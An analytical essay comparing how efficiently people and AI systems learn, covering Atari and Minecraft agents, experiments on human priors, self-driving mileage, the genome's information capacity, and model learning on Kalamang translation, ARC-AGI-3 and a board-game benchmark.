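The first EfficientZero had a median human-normalized score of 1.16 across the 26 games after two hours of play (*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021). DQN's median was 0.96 with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 raised the median to 1.29 and the mean to 2.43. Researchers still take the human scores from DeepMind's one professional tester, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) does. A program that beats these scores is better than a professional with two hours' practice, but not necessarily better than the best players.

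The mean is so high because the program does extremely well on a few games, such as Breakout, where it scored almost 14 times as much as the tester. It did worse than the tester on 11 games. On nine of these (all but Chopper Command and Kangaroo), no other program that Wang and colleagues list beat the tester either. The table groups the 11 games by the difficulties that the essay replying to Byrnes suggests, and gives EfficientZero V2's scores as percentages.

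| Likely difficulty | Games |
|---|---|
| Rewards are rare, or come long after the actions that earn them | Private Eye (0.1%), Seaquest (5%), Frostbite (25%) |
| Large mazes to explore | Amidar (10%), Alien (19%), Hero (29%), Ms. Pac-Man (29%) |
| Patient timing | Freeway (0%) |
| Not explained | Chopper Command (6%), BattleZone (35%), Kangaroo (62%) |

Freeway illustrates the problem. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores only on reaching the other side. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random rarely gets there, and its world model cannot learn to predict a reward that the program has never received. A person, by contrast, sees a road and tries to cross it. But programs don't always fail. The first EfficientZero scored 21.8 points, compared with the tester's 29.6.

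Newer programs still have these weaknesses. The method in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 1,183 on Alien, compared with the tester's 7,128, and 158 on Amidar, compared with the tester's 1,720. The benchmark also leaves out the games that most require exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester on all 57 games in the full collection in 2020, partly by rewarding itself for finding something new, but it needed about 78 billion frames, or 40 years of play, to do so on the slowest game.

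BBF, a 2023 program, also learns from two hours of play, but it has no world model. Instead, it uses large networks and trains on its stored play many times. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. This raised the average of the middle half of the scores from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. When they instead made a single network about five times as large, without adjusting the rest of the training, the score fell to 0.72.

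### Practicing in imagination

The Dreamer programs use their world models to generate long sequences of play for training the policy, instead of using them for search. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed series of easier tasks. Every copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's usual 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, but that doesn't include the time they spent learning the game.

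In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer 4 learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practiced inside that model, never playing the real game during training. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI program that had used 100 times as much data, and it found diamonds, though in fewer than one in 100 attempts. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the player's keys and mouse, it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This is encouraging for sample efficiency because video without such records is much easier to collect.

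Byrnes thinks we can learn little from results like these about how machines compare with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which played 40 million games against itself. If a later program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the other 39,999,900 in its world model, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how the program learns. He argues that for people, imagined practice replaces experience instead of adding to it, because a person who plays chess in their head has to stop paying attention to their surroundings.

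A program can match a person's two hours of play by practicing far more for each hour of play than anyone could consciously fit in. This extra practice does not change the program's sample efficiency, which counts only real play.

### What people know before they play

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people depend on prior knowledge by hiding the visual cues that let them use it. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and opens a door. The versions in the table look different but have the same layout, rules and shortest route to the door. The researchers recruited 120 people for each version and did not tell them the goal.

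| Version | What players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary pictures | 1.8 | 3 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain blocks in place of the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11 |
| Meaning reversed | Enemies that looked like coins, spikes that looked like ice cream, and so on | 6.1 | 14 |
| Surfaces hidden | Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 11 |
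| Similarity hidden | The same, with every platform and ladder in a different pattern | 7.6 | 15 |
| Objects hidden | Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all over the platforms | 7.7 | 20 |
| Objects, meaning, surfaces and similarity all hidden | No useful visual cues | 20 | 40 |

The most general knowledge helped players most. They took 2.5 minutes longer when they could no longer recognize a key or a spike, and another 3.4 minutes when they could not tell which blocks were objects. With every cue hidden, they moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. The time rose to only about three minutes when the original game was turned on its side, so that things fell sideways, or when the arrow keys were reversed.

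The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers compared people with a program on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 inputs. The program, which rewarded itself for reaching situations it could not predict, took about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers disguised the objects and surfaces, people needed 6,500 inputs, but the program still took about 4 million because it had started with no knowledge of what those things were. Making things of the same kind look different did slow the program down, probably because its convolutional network treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear.

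Hiding all the visual cues slowed people by a factor of 11 in the full game. If it did the same in the smaller game, the program would still need about 120 times as many inputs as people. A better learning algorithm doesn't explain all of this gap, because even in the hardest version people could use what they knew about gravity, arrow keys and how games usually work. The factor of 11 is also probably too low, since many people gave up and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. Newer programs also learn faster than this one, which dates from 2017.

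Priors can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a visible princess and rewards hidden elsewhere. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did.

In the 2017 Atari experiment, Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds and fish in Frostbite so that players could not identify them. This made no significant difference to first-round scores, which averaged 417, compared with 356 for the normal game. The finding is compatible with Dubey's results, because players could still see that there were separate objects, which was the knowledge that mattered most in Dubey's game. Knowing about real birds is also of little use in Frostbite, where birds push people around. Reading the manual raised the average score to 1,848, and watching someone else play for about a minute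 and a half raised it to 1,144. People can therefore avoid a lot of practice by learning from others, which DQN had no way to do.

### Giving a machine human priors

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the opposite approach and gave a program some of the knowledge that people have. They tested it and 300 people on 90 simple games, in which every object was a plain colored block. The program, EMPA, starts out with the assumptions that the world consists of objects, that some objects chase or avoid others, and that events such as pushing or destroying happen when objects touch. It then looks for the rules that best explain what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

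probability of the rules, given the play ∝ probability of the play, given the rules × prior probability of the rules

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With ten kinds of object, EMPA can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but clues can narrow these down quickly, as with the codes to Ana's safe. If each clue ruled out half of the remaining games, about 125 clues would identify the right one. EMPA also gathers informative clues by planning ways to bring together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch.

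Efficiency here is the share of a game's levels that a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games. People were more than 100 times as efficient as DDQN, an improved version of DQN, on 67 games and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22. In a game based on Zelda, people and EMPA could finish all five levels within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to finish four and did not finish the fifth within a million. DDQN is a weak standard for this comparison because it is still acting at random during the first 1,000 actions, within which people usually finished a game.

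One commenter on the essay replying to Byrnes argues that these experiments together show that much of people's advantage comes from their priors. People learn much more slowly without their usual cues, and a machine with suitable priors learns about as fast as people do. The commenter also infers that the human learning algorithm is similar to ordinary known ones.

The evidence that priors matter is strong, but the inference about the algorithm does not follow from it. EMPA differs from ordinary learning algorithms in more than its prior knowledge. When its planned exploration was replaced with mostly random exploration, or parts of its planner were removed, it failed on many games, about as often as DDQN. Knowing about objects was not enough without a good way to explore and plan. EMPA also represents rules as symbols, so its success does not show that a neural network with the same knowledge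 would learn as quickly.

EMPA also had the advantage of receiving a list of the objects and their positions instead of the picture on the screen, and of describing possible rules in the same language the researchers used to write the games. *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a critical review, points out how much of the program is hard-coded and argues that the method would not be feasible on Atari games. Tsividis and colleagues themselves leave open whether it would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely, and where people's priors come from.

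### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive in roughly 20 to 50 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system in control and a person supervising. The table converts these distances into hours at 30 miles an hour and compares them with 50 hours of practice and with 16 years of waking life (about 88,000 hours, at 15 hours a day).

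| Fleet | Hours of driving | Compared with 50 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 130,000 times as much | 76 times as much |
| Tesla | 330 million | 6.7 million times as much | 3,800 times as much |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that self-driving companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's first 16 years of life. Tesla's mileage fits this range, but Waymo's is well below it. Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, and counting those as data would raise its total.

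None of these figures measures sample efficiency properly. Fleets keep adding miles after their cars can drive, and much of that driving is routine and teaches the system little. The teenagers and the automated systems also differ in how well they drive. Newly licensed teenagers crash much more often than experienced drivers, while Waymo's own studies report that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Nobody has published how many miles of driving a system needs before it can match a new teenage driver.

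Patel also points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. This comparison is even less equal, because the person only has to learn new controls for tasks they already understand, while the robot has to learn the tasks as well.

Another possible reason for the mileage, according to the essay replying to Byrnes, is that the network in a car has to be small. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of 4 bits each. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, or 4,700 times as many. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance, so the companies may be using more mileage to compensate for small networks. The essay adds that the companies already train their systems inside world models,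 so a lack of simulated practice cannot explain the mileage.

The size of the car's computer probably explains less than this suggests, because it limits only the network that runs in the car, not the ones used in training. If a large network could learn to drive from a few hundred hours of real driving, a company could run it in a data center and use it to teach a small network in simulation. The small network might still be a worse driver, but it would not need billions of real miles.

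Byrnes makes a stronger case by comparing learners with similar amounts of experience. He accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of practice with a fleet's mileage is unfair, because the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. But he argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, even after spending the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, he says, somebody would already have used it, because this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejects the suggestions that such a system exists in principle but would be too large for a car or too expensive to train.

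The absence of such a system is evidence that something is missing, though it may not be a better learning rule. A company with thousands of cars can collect miles cheaply, so it has little reason to pay to simulate 18 years of childhood experience. Waymo has taken a step in that direction by building its driving simulator from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model.

The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially for world models that carry over between kinds of task, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is only a fifth of a teenager's waking life but 350 times as much as 50 hours of practice. Even if this optimistic guess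 is right, the machine would need far more driving time than a person, who can use what they learned elsewhere.

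## Did evolution do the pretraining?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. Many people therefore object to comparing the words a child hears with a model's entire training data. In their view, evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, and childhood is more like fine-tuning, the short training that follows.

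The objection is partly right, because animals have abilities at birth that reduce how much they need to learn. But the human genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters. People must inherit something more compact, such as rules for wiring the brain or goals that guide its learning.

### Abilities at birth

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. These abilities would be hard to learn from so little experience, even with an excellent learning algorithm.

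Deer mice provide a more controlled example. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned this from their foster mothers.

Inherited and learned abilities often work together. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they still have to learn to recognize individuals.

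It is harder to tell what human infants know at birth. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back toward a box, like a drawbridge. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped, which suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there. But a five-month-old has been awake for well over 1,000 hours, and some psychologists think the infants looked longer because they preferred the longer movement. The newborn chicks that expect hidden objects to persist are better evidence for an innate expectation, though in a different species.

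Like Botvinick and colleagues, Zador treats evolution as a slow learning process, with the number of offspring as the reward. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". If evolution counts as training, the data behind a human brain include the lives of quadrillions of animals.

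### How much can a genome hold?

A rough calculation, mostly with Zador's figures, shows how little of the brain's wiring the genome could list directly:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
2. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses in total.
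3. Specifying which of 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
4. A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strengths of the synapses.

Patel makes the same objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The essay puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, four times its actual size, but the conclusion still holds. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill almost 7,000 genomes.

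The part of the genome that concerns the brain is smaller still, because the same DNA also builds the rest of the body. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. Some of the noncoding DNA controls when and where genes are active, which affects the brain's wiring, so nobody knows exactly how much of the genome is relevant to the brain.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

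In larger animals, the genome has to specify rules for wiring neurons instead of listing each connection. Zador gives the example of connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbors, a rule that can wire a grid of any size. *The Genomic Code* (2024) similarly describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which evolution has encoded and each individual decodes as it develops.

A compact prior can still save a lot of data. Ben's list of likely codes for the safe gave him 7 bits and saved him seven clues, because each clue provided a full bit. Ordinary experience is usually much less informative. If only one sentence in 1,000 shows a child the correct rule for forming questions, one innate bit in favor of that rule could save the child about 1,000 sentences.

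The size of the genome does not settle whether some grammar is innate. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that English syntax takes 700 bits, which would fit in 350 base pairs, although the embryo would need more DNA to turn that information into neural wiring. But the genome has no room for all the facts about law, medicine and history that a large language model stores.

### A small network that builds a large one

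*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether compact rules can produce a network that works without training. A small network served as the "genome" of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the large network.

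The researchers repeated three steps 500 times:

1. Train the large network briefly on a task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones the small network generates.

The small network has too few parameters to store all of the large network's weights, so it can reproduce only regular patterns. Repeating the steps pushes the large network toward weights with such patterns.

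The table shows how well the generated networks recognized new images before any training of their own. Guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Weights per parameter of the small network | Score before training | Ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |
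| Photographs in ten categories | 361 | 56% | 89% |

In the Atari game BeamRider, a generated network played almost as well as a trained one even at about 3,500-fold compression.

The generated networks started with a higher score on the photograph task, but from there they learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score.

The head start sometimes carried over to new tasks. Networks generated for the photographs learned to read house numbers in about one epoch instead of 20, as quickly as networks that inherited every original weight. But networks generated for handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing more slowly than untrained ones.

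These compression rates are far below the 600,000-fold gap in size between the genome and a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible "genome" grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could be much more compressible. They did not test this on networks anywhere near the size of a brain. Their method also feeds what each network learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do.

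Later versions of the genomic bottleneck have given similar results. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that stores a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value, and works better at high compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones and had much more compressible weights.

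### Inherited goals

A small genome could also carry the goals of learning, or a schedule for it, such as the order in which an infant's vision sharpens. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who now runs the research organization Convergent Research, argued that these goals are important in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Developers usually train language models with a single loss function, based on predicting the next token. Marblestone thinks evolution may have built into the brain the many objectives that he and two colleagues proposed in 2016.

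It is not obvious how genes could specify a goal that involves things a person has yet to learn about. Marblestone draws on a theory by Byrnes, which divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning with innate responses. He gives the example of a spider:

1. Innate circuits detect something small and dark moving quickly toward the body, and trigger a flinch.
2. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person perceives or thinks about.
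3. It finds that the concept of a spider is a good predictor, so hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to cause alarm.

The genome needs to specify only a crude detector and a flinch, and the brain learns the rest. Such instructions could be short. If each took a kilobyte, a thousand would take up about 0.1% of the genome.

Some evidence suggests that the right innate signals can replace labeled data. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a vision program a built-in ability to detect one moving thing setting another in motion. Hands often do this, so the program learned to recognize hands from unlabeled video, and then used them to learn to tell where people were looking. Changing the training objective can also help language models, as it did with GPT-BERT.

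None of this shows that evolved goals account for a gap of a factor of thousands or more. Marblestone calls the idea a "personal hunch" and says that nobody knows what the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns to predict. In the interview, Patel asks whether the main problem might instead be how artificial networks represent what they see and hear. Marblestone replies that these questions are hard to separate without knowing more about the brain.

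Sutskever is more skeptical of explanations based on evolution. In his November 2025 interview, he accepted that evolution may have given people strong priors for vision and movement, but doubted that it did so for language, mathematics and programming. He also said he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires, the problem Byrnes's theory is meant to solve.

### Giving machines a prior

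Researchers have tried to give networks useful priors without any natural data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. "One or more copies of AB", for example, allows AB, ABAB and so on. They wrote a program that invents such languages and favors simple rules, then prepared a network in four steps:

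1. Invent a language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from the language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting parameters so that a new copy would do better after the same training.

When tested on 56 new formal languages after many thousands of training rounds, the network learned from almost as few examples as an earlier program with a built-in preference for simple rules. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many.

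The benefit almost disappeared in English. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the prepared network had a perplexity (another way of expressing loss, so lower is better) of 19.67, and the ordinary one 19.75. The preparation helped more when there was less text. With 1/32 as many words and much smaller networks, the perplexity was 51.2 for the prepared network and 57.4 for the ordinary one.

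*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) objects that the method provides only a good starting point, whereas a real Bayesian prior would keep influencing the network throughout training. This matters little if a prior is anything a learner brings to a task, but the paper's experiments are a more serious challenge. With longer training, the network began to memorize its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

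They also tested whether it had learned the rule "some number of As, then the same number of Bs". After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, it could tell where a string should end for up to 38 As. It failed on longer strings, so it had generalized beyond its examples without learning the rule itself.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) created a prior for larger language models. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbors. The researchers generated sequences of grids, each sequence with a different random rule, and removed the most predictable sequences. A model then had to predict what came next, which it could do well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

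The models trained on 164 million tokens of these generated grids, then on ordinary text. They reached the same performance 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models trained only on text, and their final perplexity was about 4–6% lower. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The program that generates the grids is tiny compared with a genome, so the experiment shows how a short set of instructions could prepare a network to learn. Waves of activity in an animal's retina before birth may prepare its brain in a similar way.

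Part of this benefit may come from poorly chosen starting parameters in the comparison models. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments and found a 5.4% improvement. But when they shrank the random numbers that initially represent each token, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the automata's advantage vanished.

In further tests, with starting parameters tuned for each method, the automata still helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on a billion. This suggests that a prior matters most when the amount of text is close to the amount of language a child receives. But the automata took extra computation, and going over the text more times worked at least as well for the same total computation.

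The largest of these gains is tenfold, on artificial languages, and the gains on English are much smaller. Evolution had far longer to find good priors, so the experiments don't put a limit on what it could have achieved. But nobody has yet built a prior that makes a language model thousands of times as sample efficient.

### Is an evolved prior part of the algorithm?

Whether evolution did the pretraining depends on what it passed on. If it passed on knowledge, such as what a face looks like, a machine could learn the same knowledge in pretraining. If this kind of knowledge explained the gap in sample efficiency, brains would seem efficient only because we count their data from birth, and they would not need a better algorithm. But the genome is probably too small for inherited knowledge to be the main explanation for abilities that depend on a lot of knowledge.

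Inherited goals, schedules and wiring rules determine how the brain learns, so they are part of its learning algorithm in the broad sense. If they explain the gap in sample efficiency, then the brain does have a better algorithm, and evolution produced it.

This would support the claim that the brain's advantage comes from its algorithm. A description of at most 750 megabytes is small by the standards of modern software, but it could still be hard to find.

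Counting a person's training data only from birth is also less unfair to machines than it seems. A language model's design and training settings come from decades of research and many earlier training runs, and its token count leaves out the data used in those runs. Anyone who counts evolution as part of the brain's training should also count this research as part of the model's.

Recent skills provide a more direct test, because evolution hasn't had time to prepare people for them. Writing is about 5,000 years old and computer programming is less than a century old, so nobody inherits knowledge of either. An adult who takes up programming has decades of other experience, but a language model learning something new also has its pretraining.

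## Does a trained model learn new things as fast as an educated adult?

Comparing an educated adult with a trained language model is fairer than comparing a child with an untrained network, because the adult and the trained model both start with a lot of prior knowledge.

That depends on how long the learning has to last. Within a single session, the best models of late 2026 learn some unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as people need, or less. Learning a skill permanently seems to take a model far more examples than a person needs, although nobody has measured the difference well.

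### Where a model keeps what it learns

A model loses what it learned from its prompt when the session ends, while a person who learns a card game usually still knows the rules the next day. Further training has lasting effects, but it usually takes many examples.

Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia combined the two in *SIEVE* (2026). They started with written material, such as 30 discount rules for a shop, and three sample questions without answers. Their method has five steps:

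1. Split the material into single statements.
2. Have a language model choose some statements that belong together and write a new question about them.
3. Check which statements the question actually requires.
4. Have the model answer the question with only those statements in its prompt.
5. Train the model to give the same answer without the statements.

After training on up to 16,000 of these invented questions, a model with 8 billion parameters did about as well from memory as it had with the material in its prompt, or better. The only outside data were the written material and the three questions. The model made the other exercises itself, much as the Atari programs practice inside their world models. Lasting learning therefore does not always require many outside examples, although in this case it took a lot of practice.

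A model can also save notes and read them later. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026), a program turned 72 chess tutorial videos into a textbook with a table of contents. A model that consulted the textbook played against the same model without it, and had the stronger position after the opening in 69% of games. Its scores on chess questions also rose as the program processed more videos, although the model's parameters never changed.

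### Learning a language from one book

The strongest case that models learn as efficiently as people comes from a translation test on Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. One person studied the same materials and took the same test. The test score, chrF, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a correct one, based on the short sequences of letters they share.

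The person scored 57.0 when translating from English into Kalamang, and the best model scored 45.8. A year later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, scored 59.1 (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025, *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*). The comparison is unusually even because neither learner knew the language beforehand and both had the same book.

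The test was also very small. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that it had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person may have learned from them while translating. They also gave a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 different parts of the book to test which ones a model uses. The scores below use a stricter measure that takes word order into account, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

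| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated words and sentences only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated words and sentences make up less than a fifth of the book, but they provide nearly all of the benefit. When the example sentences came with word-by-word notes, the model scored 33.7 translating into Kalamang, 0.7 points below its score with the whole book. Shaw and colleagues also found that translated sentences helped most with Kanuri, a language spoken by about 10 million people in and around Nigeria, and that the grammar was not enough by itself.

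These results weaken the claim that models study a grammar as a linguist would, but not the claim that they learn from little data, since the useful part of the Kalamang book is only about 18,000 words long. Nobody has tested how well a person would do with the examples alone.

Training can also improve a model's ability to learn from its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for one set of languages, then tested them on five languages that were not in the training, including Kalamang. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average chrF scores on those five languages.

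| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 18 |
| Imitating correct translations | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with chrF as the reward | 27 |

Imitation worked better on the languages used in training but made the model worse at most of the new ones. Reinforcement learning taught the model how to use a dictionary and examples, and this skill carried over to new languages. But the later learning was fast partly because of the slower training before it, which used about 23,600 sentence pairs.

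### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently people and machines learn something new. In the first version, each puzzle shows two to four pairs of colored grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tests avoid language and specialized knowledge and rely only on "core knowledge", which includes basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes (Chollet, 2026).

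The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score for each level compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline:

score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

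Models overtook people on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 model, scored 99.9% in its best run. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December.

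These scores come from a setup that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. The first setup is the more natural comparison with people, who do not forget their thoughts after every move.

The human baseline is also higher than the typical participant's performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. Every game was solved by at least two people, but in the 25 games with published results, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The baseline for each level is now the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

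On this test, a trained model needs less experience than a typical person. But the count includes only actions in the game, not the model's reasoning between them. The games are also simpler than most real tasks, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. And if developers trained their models on the public games or on imitations of them, the models would have had practice that the human players lacked, just as Harlow's monkeys had practice after seeing many pairs of objects.

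### Does ARC favor people's visual priors?

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ARC puzzles are mostly about visual ideas, such as reflection, symmetry and gravity, which people know from a lifetime of seeing. Language models usually receive the grids as text, so they have to work out which squares are next to each other.

To test this, the researchers treated the first version of ARC as a task of turning one image into another. Their network had only 18 million parameters and no pretraining on text or photographs. Its design and training made it more likely to relate neighboring squares and to treat a pattern the same way at any position or size. It scored 54.5%, and a combination of several networks scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person.

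This supports the objection that people's early lead on ARC came partly from suitable priors. However, the network had first trained on about 400,000 example pairs from 400 other puzzles, so it was not learning from nothing.

The network also shows that parameters can change usefully from very few examples. For each new puzzle, it trained for about 70 seconds on the two to four pairs provided, along with flipped, rotated and recolored copies. But the changes helped only with that puzzle, so this was closer to learning from examples in a prompt than to acquiring a lasting skill.

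### Getting better with practice

ARC-AGI-3 games are short. The research organization Epoch AI tests slower learning with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game. Players build a deck of cards and then pursue up to 21 objectives. The part Epoch uses takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays it ten times, taking notes, and is scored on the better of its last two games.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that three leading models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 games. An expert had completed 20 objectives, far more than any of the models. The models tried few different decks and repeated basic mistakes, such as rushing toward objectives before dealing with threats. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but only because they started out better.

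Epoch AI then recruited 15 people with varying experience of such games, 13 of whom stayed in the study. They played through a text interface on the same terms as the models, for up to 60 hours. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best person completed all 21 objectives, and that since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best.

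A high score could come from general skill at games rather than from practice, so Epoch also compares a model's results after ten games with its results after only two. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. In July, the extra games had made no difference or lowered results.

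It is unclear whether people gain more than this. Epoch measured people's improvement from their first two games to their last two, and the players knew that the first games would not count. The models' improvement also depends heavily on their notes. An outside audit in July found that these notes were often contradictory and full of irrelevant stories. Epoch decided not to make the models reorganize their notes, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

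### What it takes to add a professional skill

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a large gap remains. Even if pretraining only substitutes for evolution, that does not explain why models need so much data for each skill they learn afterward. An educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. But AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and produce grading guides for each professional skill, such as polishing a Word document or drafting a securities filing.

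The model then practices through reinforcement learning, making hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The model needs many attempts because the reward may depend only on whether an answer is right. If it succeeds once in 500 attempts, it gets about one success to learn from for every 500 tries. If it never succeeds, it learns nothing, which is why it trains on the experts' examples first.

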